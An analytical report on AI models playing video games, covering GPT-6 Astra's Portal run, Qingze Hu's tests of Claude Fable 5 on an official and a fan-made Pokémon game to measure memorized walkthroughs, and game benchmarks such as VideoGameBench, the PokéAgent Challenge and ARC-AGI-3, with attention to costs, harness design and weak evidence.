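A searchable history could help with the problem Hu saw when Kimi K3 rewrote its Pokémon notes and lost the record of a finished errand. A model can search its old windows for what its notes left out, but only if it realizes that something is missing. Because cozyblaze did not compare Portal runs with and without a searchable history, this run doesn't show how much it helps.

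### Time, calls and cost

Astra started at 5:00 p.m. San Francisco time on 4 September and reached the credits at 4:43 p.m. the next day. The table shows the reported totals divided by the 3,336 tool calls.

| Measure | Whole run | Average per tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 23 hours 43 minutes | About 26 seconds |
| Play in the edited video | About 2 hours | About 2 seconds |
| All tokens | 434.8 million | About 130,000 |
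| Cached input | 426.4 million | About 128,000 |
| List-price cost | $571.18 | About 17 cents |

The two-hour figure comes from a video with the pauses cut out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* compares that video with about 24 hours of original streams. Two hours is 120 of the run's 1,423 minutes, so the game was paused for about 92% of the run. Even if the true playing time was 15 minutes shorter or longer, the share is still between 90% and 93%. Notebookcheck's description of the full recording as roughly 24 hours of gameplay is therefore misleading.

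Astra took about as long per call as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini did in the Pokémon streams. The Portal run took a day instead of weeks mainly because it needed far fewer calls.

The 26-second average also spans a change in how Astra ran. It began at its highest reasoning setting, but a capacity shortage at the service interrupted the session, and after the restart it ran in Fast mode, for which OpenAI charges double. The wall-clock time includes the interruption, so the average working call took somewhat less than 26 seconds. Some calls may also have done something other than play, such as fetch another screenshot.

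Cozyblaze's $200 monthly Codex Pro subscription covered the run. The $571.18 is what the tokens would have cost through OpenAI's programming interface, and it roughly fits the standard rates. At $1 per million, the cached input comes to about $426. The other 8.4 million tokens account for the remaining $145, or about $17 per million, which is between the $10 rate for new input and the $50 rate for output.

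At Fast mode's rates, however, the cached input alone would cost about $853. Either Astra used Fast mode for only a small part of the run, or cozyblaze calculated the whole price at standard rates. In the second case, the true list price was higher than the headlines reported.

### Timing, failed attempts and the final boss

Portal often requires exact timing. A player may have to fire a portal in mid-air, or step through one just as a moving platform passes the other portal. With the harness, these moves required planning rather than fast reflexes. Astra could analyze a frozen scene for as long as it needed and then specify when each input should happen, and the add-on timed the inputs more precisely than a person could.

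Astra could not react while a plan was running. If a jump went wrong in the first second of a ten-second plan, the remaining inputs would still run. Short plans reduce this problem, and the average of about two seconds of play per call suggests that Astra mostly moved a little, checked the result and planned again. The average doesn't show how often it wrote a long plan for a difficult manoeuvre.

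When the character dies, Portal reloads a recent save, so a failed jump or a fight lost to a gun turret would set Astra back without ending the run. Rocky describes a continuous cycle of observing, planning, acting and revising, but gives no count of deaths or failed plans.

Portal has 19 test chambers, followed by a long escape and a final fight, so Astra averaged more than a hundred calls for each part of the game. Someone who knows the solution to a chamber can usually carry it out in far fewer moves. Astra probably spent many of its calls lining up shots, correcting its position and repeating failed attempts. Counting the calls in the session logs could help separate the puzzles Astra misunderstood from those it understood but carried out clumsily.

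The last opponent is GLaDOS, the computer that runs the test chambers. The player has to use portals to send rockets back at her, pick up the parts that fall off and drop them into an incinerator. A countdown of about six minutes runs for most of the fight. Astra must have won, because the game reached its credits, but the game paused while Astra reasoned, so the countdown advanced only while a plan was running. Each call produced about two seconds of play on average, so six minutes leaves room for roughly 170 calls. If the game had kept running while Astra reasoned, the same six minutes would have allowed about 14.

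### What one success can show

Tom's Hardware reports that Cozyblaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark and said that many problems remain. But Cozyblaze was surprised that it had happened so soon, and saw it as a small glimpse of OpenAI's 2016 goal of a single agent that could solve many different games.

The run shows that a general model can keep solving spatial problems until it finishes a 3D game, without hints from a person. This is an advance on the Claude models that spent weeks or months stuck at one point in Pokémon. A model that regularly lost track of its position or held on to a false belief about a puzzle could hardly have completed every chamber in 3,336 calls. The comparison is limited because Portal's fixed order of chambers leaves less to remember and the coordinates removed one source of error.

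A single success is weak evidence of how often Astra would finish. A model that completes only one run in twenty still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. People are also more likely to publicize a run that reaches the credits than one that stalls halfway. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much stronger evidence, since a model would need a success rate of about 74% to have even a 5% chance of that result. Ten attempts like this one would cost about $5,700 at list prices and take around ten days if run one after another.

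The run included no other model, so it can't support Notebookcheck's conclusion that Astra was far ahead of other models at spatial reasoning in this kind of environment. Notebookcheck based the comparison on what it took to be the priorities of Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, rather than on their models' results in Portal. The harness is public, so someone could now test several models with the same screenshots, coordinates and controls.

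The run also doesn't show that Astra can play in real time. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate on browser games roughly halved when Zhao and colleagues stopped pausing the games for each call, and Astra took about four times as long per call in Portal as that model did. A gun turret can kill the character within seconds, so in real time the character would often have died before Astra could send its next plan.

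Unlike a first-time player, Astra may already have learned solutions to Portal's puzzles from the many walkthroughs online. OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, more than 18 years after the game's release, and switching off web search could not remove what it had learned in training. Notebookcheck was therefore probably wrong to call the environment unfamiliar.

Astra has done well on puzzles designed to be new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without instructions. But those games are turn-based, so they don't test whether Astra could judge a jump in a 3D game it had never read about.

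## The same model on a familiar and an unfamiliar game

A model that finishes a famous game may rely on what it sees on the screen, walkthroughs it read in training, or both. Running the same model on a famous game and an obscure one gives some idea of how much the walkthroughs help. Qingze Hu did this in the summer of 2026 with Claude Fable 5, after Anthropic announced that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone.

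### What Anthropic published

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the launch page, Anthropic said that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with harnesses that gave them helpful tools, but that Fable 5 had beaten it with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to a caption, Claude played from start to finish with no maps, navigation aids or extra game-state data.

The only evidence released with the claim was a 52-second time-lapse video, *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*. Anthropic did not publish the number of steps, tokens or attempts, the cost, or the harness code. It also did not say whether the game paused while Claude thought, or what kind of notes Claude could keep. By 4 November 2026 it had added none of this to the launch page, where the only dated edit concerns gene-therapy research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report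 of more than 300 pages on the model's tests, lists no Pokémon run in the contents of its capabilities chapter.

The number of attempts matters most, because the video would look the same whether Claude succeeded on its first attempt or its twentieth.

### Hu's partial repetition

To check the claim, Hu had to guess what Anthropic's harness looked like. Hershey had released a simple open-source Pokémon harness, which sends the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory. Hu worked out what would be left of it without the features that the caption ruled out. Hu assumed that Anthropic had kept summaries of past play and notes that the model writes itself, the two kinds of memory that the company describes in its writing on harnesses. The result was the screen-only harness described earlier, which has about 800 lines of code, one tool for pressing buttons and another for rewriting the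 notes.

Where Anthropic had not specified a condition, Hu tried to choose the harder option but did not always succeed. For example, Hu meant the game to run in real time, but it seems to have stood still for most of the session. The prompt also included advice drawn from failed early runs, such as pressing START to escape an intro that would otherwise loop forever. Anthropic's conditions could therefore have been harder than Hu's in some respects.

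Fable 5 played once, on 13 July 2026, with a limit of 2,000 turns and a Chinese fan translation of the game.

| Milestone | Turn | List-price cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Oak's Parcel delivered | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| End of run, on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

This was a strong result for screen-only play, since the best models had scored less than 1% on Pokémon Crystal in VideoGameBench, a fixed test of old games. Fable 5 also learned from some of its mistakes. After failing to climb a ledge on the first road, it found the gap, wrote down that ledges can only be crossed downward, and had no more trouble with them.

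One badge out of eight is not enough to support Hu's conclusion that finishing the game now depended on budget rather than capability. Claude Opus 4.6 got through most of Pokémon Red quickly and then spent months stuck in Victory Road, near the end. Hu's run does make Anthropic's claim more believable, because Fable 5 made steady progress with very little help, but it stopped long before the caves and puzzles that earlier models had failed to get through.

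### Signs that the model remembered the game

Hu was ready to publish the result as a simple confirmation, then read the model's reasoning in the logs. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also planned to go north to Viridian City, collect Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, which a shop clerk handed over at turn 219.

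The turn numbers may be slightly off, because Hu's list of milestones puts the battle with the rival at turn 72, before the note that predicts it. But the parcel appeared far too late for the model to have read its name on the screen. This is better evidence than the passages where the model describes itself as recalling something, since those descriptions may not reflect how it reached an answer.

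On Route 3, Fable 5 also recognized an ordinary opponent by his opening line about shorts and tried to remember his team. It used the English names of towns and characters throughout, although the screen showed them in Chinese. The names are weaker evidence, since a model could know the translations without knowing the route.

Hu told the model in the prompt not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. Fable 5 partly followed this instruction. It treated what it remembered as a prediction until it saw confirmation on the screen, but it still used the prediction to decide where to go. A prompt cannot remove what a model learned in training, and a model needs some of that knowledge even to recognize a health bar.

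*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of knowledge directly, using 100 short questions about how to progress in each of four games, such as which item identifies the ghosts in Pokémon Tower. Two of the games, Red and Crystal, are official, and the other two, Brown and Prism, are fan-made games built on them with new regions and stories. The models answered each question separately, without searching the web.

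| Correct answers | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (official) | 97% | 100% | 60% | 92% |
| Brown (fan-made, built on Red) | 8% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Crystal (official) | 93% | 100% | 61% | 94% |
| Prism (fan-made, built on Crystal) | 16% | 29% | 16% | 15% |

Fable 5 was not tested, but the other models' scores make it very likely that it knows the official games well. The scores also help answer Hu's question in *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) of whether Anthropic had trained Claude specially on Pokémon because of its public stream. Hu proposed giving the same quiz to several companies' models, and reasoned that the suspicion would be unfounded if they all knew the game equally well. OpenAI's model did slightly better than Claude on Red, and the smallest model did much worse than the others. Training a large model on ordinary web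 text seems enough to explain this knowledge, although a quiz cannot rule out extra training in playing the game.

Knowing about a game does not guarantee good play. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built from adventure games, GPT-4o had specific knowledge of one game but failed to carry out the matching action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such knowledge and still did better overall. Memory can also mislead a model. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, every model at first mistakes the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City for a shop because its roof is blue, the colour of shops in later games.

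Fable 5 had the same kind of trouble in FireRed. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, a small maze, it took another 702 turns, more than a third of the whole run, to reach Pewter City on the other side. It caught a Pikachu on the way, so it may have spent some of that time in the forest on purpose. But it still didn't have a quick way through, even though it knew that Pewter City came next.

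Recall is also a poor explanation for why Fable 5 needed less help than earlier Claude models, because those models had learned from walkthroughs too. Unless Fable 5 remembers the game in much more detail than they did, most of the improvement probably came from better vision and planning.

### A game with almost no guides

For the comparison, Hu chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game in which the player joins the gang that is the enemy in the official games. Hu used a Chinese translation of the Spanish original, released in January 2026, and considered the game essentially absent from Fable 5's training data. The limit was again 2,000 turns.

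Fable 5 got about halfway through the first mission of the prologue. Hu estimated that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get that far, and 2.5 to 3 hours to match its progress in FireRed. The table also includes a run of Pokémon Sapphire, an official game set in a different region. Hu described that run in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026).

| | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket Edition |
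|---|---|---|---|
| First badge | Turn 1,785 | About turn 1,110 | Not reached |
| Position at turn 2,000 | Just past the first badge | Facing the second gym leader | Halfway through the first mission |
| Wall-clock time | 6 h 45 min | 7 h 11 min | 8 h 43 min |
| List-price cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | About 687,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | Not reported | 905 |
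| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | Not reported | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | Not reported | 11% |

Fable 5 coped with much of the new game. It worked out the menus and battles, and after losing to a fellow recruit it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It updated its notes 66 times, compared with 68 in FireRed.

It struggled mainly with navigation. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball sign, noted that it looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it received a quest that pointed to the Pokémon Center on that island. It went back to the base where it had started, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing in its notes which staircase might lead to the town.

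This suggests that a walkthrough memorized in training could help Fable 5 find a building in FireRed that it didn't record in its notes. In the fan-made game, it had only its notes and a short history, so it effectively lost any place it didn't record.

### How much of the gap memory explains

Hu added up the differences between the two runs and called the total a rough estimate of what memorized walkthroughs are worth. That claim is too strong because the runs differed in more than the model's knowledge, as Hu partly acknowledged.

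The maps are the most obvious difference. FireRed begins in a tiny town with a straightforward road north, while Team Rocket Edition begins in a warehouse maze where floor pads move the player from room to room. Anyone would take longer to find the way through the maze, with or without a guide. Hu's estimates of human playing time correct for some of this, but they are estimates, and a maze that takes a person five extra minutes could take a model hundreds of extra turns; the Team Rocket Hideout took Claude Opus 4.5 thousands of turns.

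The harness may have changed too. After the FireRed run, Hu rewrote the instructions for notes and summaries to give the model more freedom. Before the Sapphire run, Hu also removed the advice to press no more than five buttons at a time. The post on Team Rocket Edition describes the harness as the same but does not name the version. If Hu used the newer version, Sapphire is the fairer comparison for tokens and cost. Team Rocket Edition took 80% more output tokens than FireRed and cost 54% more. Compared with Sapphire, it took about 34% more output tokens and cost 21% more.

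Fable 5 got further in Sapphire than in FireRed, however, so the progress gap between Sapphire and Team Rocket Edition is even wider. Hu found the same signs of recall in Sapphire. Before entering the first forest, the model predicted a fight with a gang member and a scene with a researcher. Yet it called the game Ruby, Sapphire's twin version, throughout and never checked which one it was playing.

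The measures of getting stuck are less reliable than they look. "Blocked" is a count of a word in the model's own text, and the model wrote much more text in the second game:

- FireRed: 264 uses in 513,000 output tokens, or about 0.51 per thousand.
- Team Rocket Edition: 905 uses in 921,000 output tokens, or about 0.98 per thousand.

The rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the raw count. Dividing by the amount of text may overcorrect, because a model that keeps hitting walls probably also writes more about them. The share of repeated frames is a more objective measure, and it rose only from 8% to 11%. A step into a wall usually leaves the picture unchanged, so three times as many collisions should have produced a larger rise. However, a collision during a longer sequence of presses may not produce a repeated frame if the character moves before hitting the wall.

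The "one-third" figure for progress is also rough, since Hu's ranges allow anything from 2.5 to 4.5 times as much progress in FireRed. Hu estimated that Fable 5 had completed about 10% of FireRed's main story but only 1% of Team Rocket Edition's. Most of that larger gap comes from the length of the fan-made game, which Hu estimated at 60 to 80 hours or more. In a 25-hour game like FireRed, the same 40 to 60 minutes would be about 3% or 4%.

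Team Rocket Edition was also partly familiar to the model. Its opening base is a warehouse that also appears in the official FireRed, and Fable 5 remembered that the original had doors with passwords. The comparison is therefore between detailed and patchy knowledge, and patchy knowledge might sometimes be worse than none.

The biggest problem for Hu's explanation is an earlier attempt at Pokémon Crystal, an official game with decades of guides. Hu ran it in Chinese with Fable 5 on the same harness, and in 763 turns, including several restarts, the model never got past the first road. Hu attributed this to a vaguer memory of Crystal, since the model knew the next town and errand but not the way there. But in the quiz by Ashok and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 answered 93% of the Crystal questions correctly, almost as many as for Red. The quiz tested facts about the story and the connections between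 places, so a model could pass it without remembering where the gaps in a row of ledges are. One run per game is too few to tell whether that detailed memory matters more than knowing the story, or whether a single awkward stretch of map can ruin a run whatever the model knows.

Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* (2026), Hu reported that with the same harness and game, Kimi K3 reached only the middle of Viridian Forest in about 2,000 turns. K3 had prior knowledge of the parcel but not of the layout of the roads, and Hu took this as a sign that remembering the map has a major effect. However, K3 is a cheaper model and may simply play less well. Forgetting to deliver the parcel also used up about 470 turns.

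The play tests by Ashok and colleagues are more useful because the games in each pair share an engine and controls. The researchers ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on Red and Brown with a harness that never read the game's memory. On the first frame of Red, the model already planned to leave town and trigger the scene with Professor Oak. Within 100 cycles of the harness, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival and brought the parcel back to the laboratory. In Brown, it spent its first 100 steps in the starting town, talking to people in their houses, then got stuck in a loop and never got a Pokémon. The contrast between Crystal and Prism was similar.

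The first goal is harder in Brown, though, because the player has to walk to the next town to meet the professor, whereas Oak stops the player at the edge of the first town in Red. Even so, Gemini's plan on the first frame of Red could only have come from memory, and it sent the model in the right direction. Together with Hu's logs, this makes it very likely that remembered walkthroughs help, mostly by supplying the next step. We still don't know how much of Fable 5's threefold gap they explain.

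Newer models may also depend on them less. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Ashok and colleagues report that the best score had reached 99.9% by September. Those games are much simpler than Pokémon and show the whole playing area at once, so a high score does not mean a model could find its way around an unfamiliar island.

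### The shuffled-map experiment

Hu proposed a better test, in which Fable 5 would play the official FireRed with its geography secretly rearranged. The graphics, menus and battles would stay the same, but the model's memory of the map would be wrong. Fable 5 should do much worse on the new map than on the original if memory explains most of the gap, and about as well if the mazes in Team Rocket Edition were the main problem.

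Hu had not published a result by 9 September 2026, when the post on Team Rocket Edition was still the newest on the blog. The test is technically feasible. Game Rant's *Pokemon Emerald Mod Randomizes Entire Map* describes a fan-made tool that changes where every door in Pokémon Emerald leads, so a player might walk out of a Pokémon Center into a cave. Its makers had to let players teleport and fly from anywhere to keep them from getting trapped.

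Shuffling every door would make the game harder for anyone, which would bring back the problem with Team Rocket Edition. A fairer version would keep each road and maze about as hard as before and change only how they connect, for example by moving Viridian City from north of the first town to south of it. People who have never played FireRed could try both maps to check whether they are equally hard.

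Even then, a test on a shuffled map would measure the effect of wrong memories, which could be worse than having none. A third version with the same shuffled map but new names and graphics would help separate the two effects, because the model would have less reason to apply what it remembers.

Each version would also need several runs. Hu paid $73.50 to $113.44 for 2,000 turns of FireRed and Team Rocket Edition. At those prices, five runs on the original map and five on a shuffled one would cost about $735 to $1,134.

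## Game tests with fixed rules

Hu's two games had different maps and possibly different harnesses, and Hu ran each comparison only once. A fixed test removes most of these differences. Every model starts at the same point, uses the same harness and stops under the same rule, and a formula chosen in advance turns its progress into a score. Ideally, each model also plays several times, so readers can judge how much of a result is luck. The designers must still decide how much help the harness gives, which can affect the score as much as the choice of model.

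### VideoGameBench and its early scores

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models with almost no help on ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II, Civilization and Pokémon Crystal. (The first author is Alex Zhang, not the Joel Zhang who runs the Gemini stream.) Three of the games are secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a harness to them. The model receives raw frames, a short description of the goal and controls, and a scratchpad for its own notes. The rules forbid maps, overlays and game-state data.

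To score runs automatically, the researchers took pictures of the end of each level from YouTube walkthroughs. Software compares every frame of a run with these pictures. The score depends on how far into the walkthrough the last matched picture appears, so a run whose last completed level ends six minutes into a two-hour video would score 5%.

The main version runs in real time. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses while the model thinks and counts three of the test games. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the best result, with 0.48% on the main version and 1.6% on Lite. Pausing seems to have tripled the score, but in both versions each model reached just one checkpoint, the first in Kirby's Dream Land, which is worth 4.8% of that game:

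- Main version: 4.8% ÷ 10 games = 0.48%.
- Lite: 4.8% ÷ 3 games = 1.6%.

For these two models, the whole increase comes from dividing by fewer games. GPT-4o did benefit, since it reached the Kirby checkpoint only when the game paused. Zhang and colleagues report that every model played noticeably better with pauses, but none got past the very beginning of any game.

The models often identified the right action but failed to carry it out. In a Zelda game, all of them identified the exit at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. In a practice game, Claude and Gemini could click on all ten targets, but when they had to drag a marker along a path, Claude completed one level of ten and Gemini none.

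The paper appeared in May 2025, the same month Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on Joel Zhang's stream. In the paper's test, the same model did not reach the first checkpoint of Pokémon Crystal, a similar game. The researchers attribute the difference to the stream's navigation tools, memory aids and changing prompts. Time may also have contributed, because the test, unlike the stream, cut off runs that made too little progress.

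The published scores cover only models from spring 2025 or earlier, so they are little evidence of how current ones would do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone and the card game Slay the Spire through ordinary computer use. It also completed a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. A current model would probably score far above 0.48%, at least on the slower games, but these successes came from separate runs under different rules.

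*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six games and a harness that lets researchers switch aids for perception, memory and reasoning on and off. Running the same model with and without an aid shows what the aid contributes.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge began as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. In its battling track, programs fight each other in a simulator that supplies the state of the battle as data. In its speedrun track, programs try to get through the opening of Pokémon Emerald as fast as possible.

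*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) divides the route into 15 milestones, from the hero's home town to victory over Roxanne, the first gym leader. Systems rank by the number of milestones they reach. Those that reach all 15 rank by time, and the number of actions breaks ties. An action is one set of button presses, so it corresponds to a turn rather than a single input.

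The game keeps running while the model computes its next action. Systems receive the screen image and basic facts about the team, such as each Pokémon's species, level and health. They have to work out items, obstacles and puzzles for themselves.

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, Karten and colleagues describe every system on five points: what it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any extra training. They also ran five models on their own harness. Its central model plans the route and can call a path-finding tool or helpers for battles and gym puzzles. Another helper checks whether a goal is complete, because the central model sometimes moved on too early. The researchers left out web search because advice from fan sites, some of it for other versions of the game, sometimes made play worse.

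| Player | Time to beat Roxanne | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 min | |
| Heatz, competition winner | 40 min 13 s | 1,608 |
| Average human player | 1 h 22 min | |
| anthonys, fastest team using only a language model and harness | 1 h 29 min | |
| Deepest, fifth in the competition | | 649 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organizers' harness | About 2 h 24 min on average | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organizers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min | |

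Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model, harness and starting point. Hu also found a roughly threefold gap between a familiar and an unfamiliar game, based on one run of each. Claude Fable 5 may be steadier than Sonnet 4.5, but chance alone could plausibly produce much of that gap.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models, with GPT-5.2 between them in time and cost. Gemini 3 Flash needed more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but finished sooner, because its faster responses more than made up for the extra actions.

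The competition results show the same trade-off. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six reached all 15 milestones. Heatz used a language model to write scripts, then trained small neural networks on them, and the finished system took about 1.5 seconds per action. Deepest needed the fewest actions of the six and would have won if the rules had counted actions instead of time. But it was slower than anthonys, so it must have averaged more than eight seconds per action.

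Models without a harness made effectively no progress. General coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, also struggled because they lost track of their place in the story. Karten and colleagues concluded that models needed a suitable harness to make any progress. Within two months, a longer test on the same game gave reason to qualify that conclusion.

### Five harnesses over 24 hours

Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, extended the route to the third gym, with 31 milestones, and gave each run 24 hours. Joel Zhang is one of the authors. They compared five versions of the harness:

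- **Minimal:** the picture, a text map of the visible tiles, and the buttons.
- **Expert:** a hand-built harness with path-finding, battle calculators and a list of goals.
- **Self-improving:** a harness that starts out minimal and changes during play.
- **Inherited and frozen:** the finished harness from an earlier self-improving run, with no further changes.
- **Inherited and updating:** the same inherited harness, which continues to change.

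In the self-improving versions, the model periodically reviews its recent play for loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then rewrites its instructions, helpers, small programs and notes. The game continues from the same point, so the model can learn from problems that appear only late in a run. A bad edit could make play worse. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a general-purpose harness, built on this idea, that keeps earlier versions so that it can undo a change.

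The table gives the median share of milestones and the median list-price cost for the three Gemini models. For Flash, the last column shows the inherited and updating version, because the other two gave more erratic results.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

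Progress depended much more on the model than on which of these harnesses it used. With the minimal harness, the strongest model reached almost five times as many milestones as the weakest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-improving harness mainly reduced the cost, by about 40%, likely in part because the model wrote programs for walking between places, which replaced many separate decisions. At first, these programs chose routes almost 50% longer than the shortest possible one, but repairs soon brought the difference below 10%. Flash-Lite could not make good use of the self-improving harness and did worse with it.

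The 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to reconcile with the claim that models need an elaborate harness to make any progress. The model was newer, but the conditions were also easier. It had a text map taken from the game's memory, so it did not rely on the screen alone. The emulator also advanced by a fixed number of frames per step, which suggests that slow answers did not put the model at a disadvantage in the game. Testing the same model without the map would show how much of the 98% it could reach by reading the screen.

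Comparisons with the expert harness are less clear. Karten and colleagues counted button presses up to the second gym and found that the self-improving harness closed most of the gap between minimal and expert, but remained behind in gyms and long battles. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), also compares five harnesses over 24 hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that the self-built versions matched or beat the expert harness for about the first 80% of the route. The two studies may have measured efficiency differently, but both found that a model could build much of what an engineer would otherwise supply. According to the thesis, an inherited harness sped up the early game by as much as 20%, but a frozen one did worse in harder areas.

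*Continual Harness* also compares two models more cleanly than the earlier streams did. Using the same harness for Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60% fewer tokens. The largest difference came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Both models had trouble there, but after safer attempts failed, Gemini 3 Pro stepped into a pit and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on false assumptions and took 16,403 turns to get the next badge. Each model had only one run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

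### ARC-AGI-3

Models may have memorized guides to Pokémon Emerald, which came out in 2004. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using games designed to be unlike any existing ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols and come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. The public can play 25 of them, 55 are for testing companies' models, and the other 55 are for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of the ten completed every level. They also required that random inputs solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

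Each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The harness sends it to the model as text, so the model does not need to interpret a picture. The model replies with the name of an action, such as one of five keys or undo. To click on a cell, it gives two coordinates from 0 to 63, according to ARC Prize's documentation. Nothing moves until the model acts. A high score shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, but it is little evidence of how well the model interprets images or how quickly it reacts.

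The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the model used compared with a typical person who completed it:

Level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

The formula gives a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 a score of (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, and a model that takes twice as many actions as the person 25%. It caps the ratio at 1.15, so one very efficient level cannot make up for many poor ones. But the harness stops a model that has used five times as many actions as the person, so a level completed at that limit earns 4%.

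Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games. Because of the squaring, a model can finish every game and still score only 25%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

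### Scores from March to November 2026

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% for $26,098 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The November figures come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard harness, the only condition in the table that the two models share.

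Both harnesses use the same games and scoring. The standard one carries forward the model's visible replies, including any notes it chooses to write. The adapted one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction when the history gets long. The September headlines compared the best result from each harness, but these came from different reasoning settings. The full results, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100, allow a comparison at the same setting:

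| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapted harness scored higher and cost less at every setting. At high effort, it raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by 54%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so the adapted scores are too close together to rank the settings. The 99.9% is the best of six results, so about 98% is a better estimate of what Astra usually scores with this harness.

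The headline results cost about $475 per game on the standard harness and $342 on the adapted one, averaged over the 55 games used for company models. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. All twelve of Astra's results cost more than the policy's limit of $10,000 per run, so applying the limit strictly would have excluded them.

### Why keeping the reasoning helps

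Models like Astra reason privately before they answer, and the standard harness discards that reasoning after every action. If the model works out that a blue block opens a gate, it can use that later only if it also wrote it in its visible reply. Otherwise it sees its past moves without the plan behind them and has to work out the rule again.

When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it also found that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. Some levels take a person about 50 actions, so even a model that played as efficiently as a person could lose its first observations of a level before finishing it. With compaction, the rules it learned from those early screens can survive in the summary.

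An invented example illustrates the effect on cost. Suppose a model uses 5,000 reasoning tokens to work out a game's rules and another 300 to choose each move. It plays 100 turns at Astra's standard rates of $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens. The example leaves out the screens because both harnesses send them.
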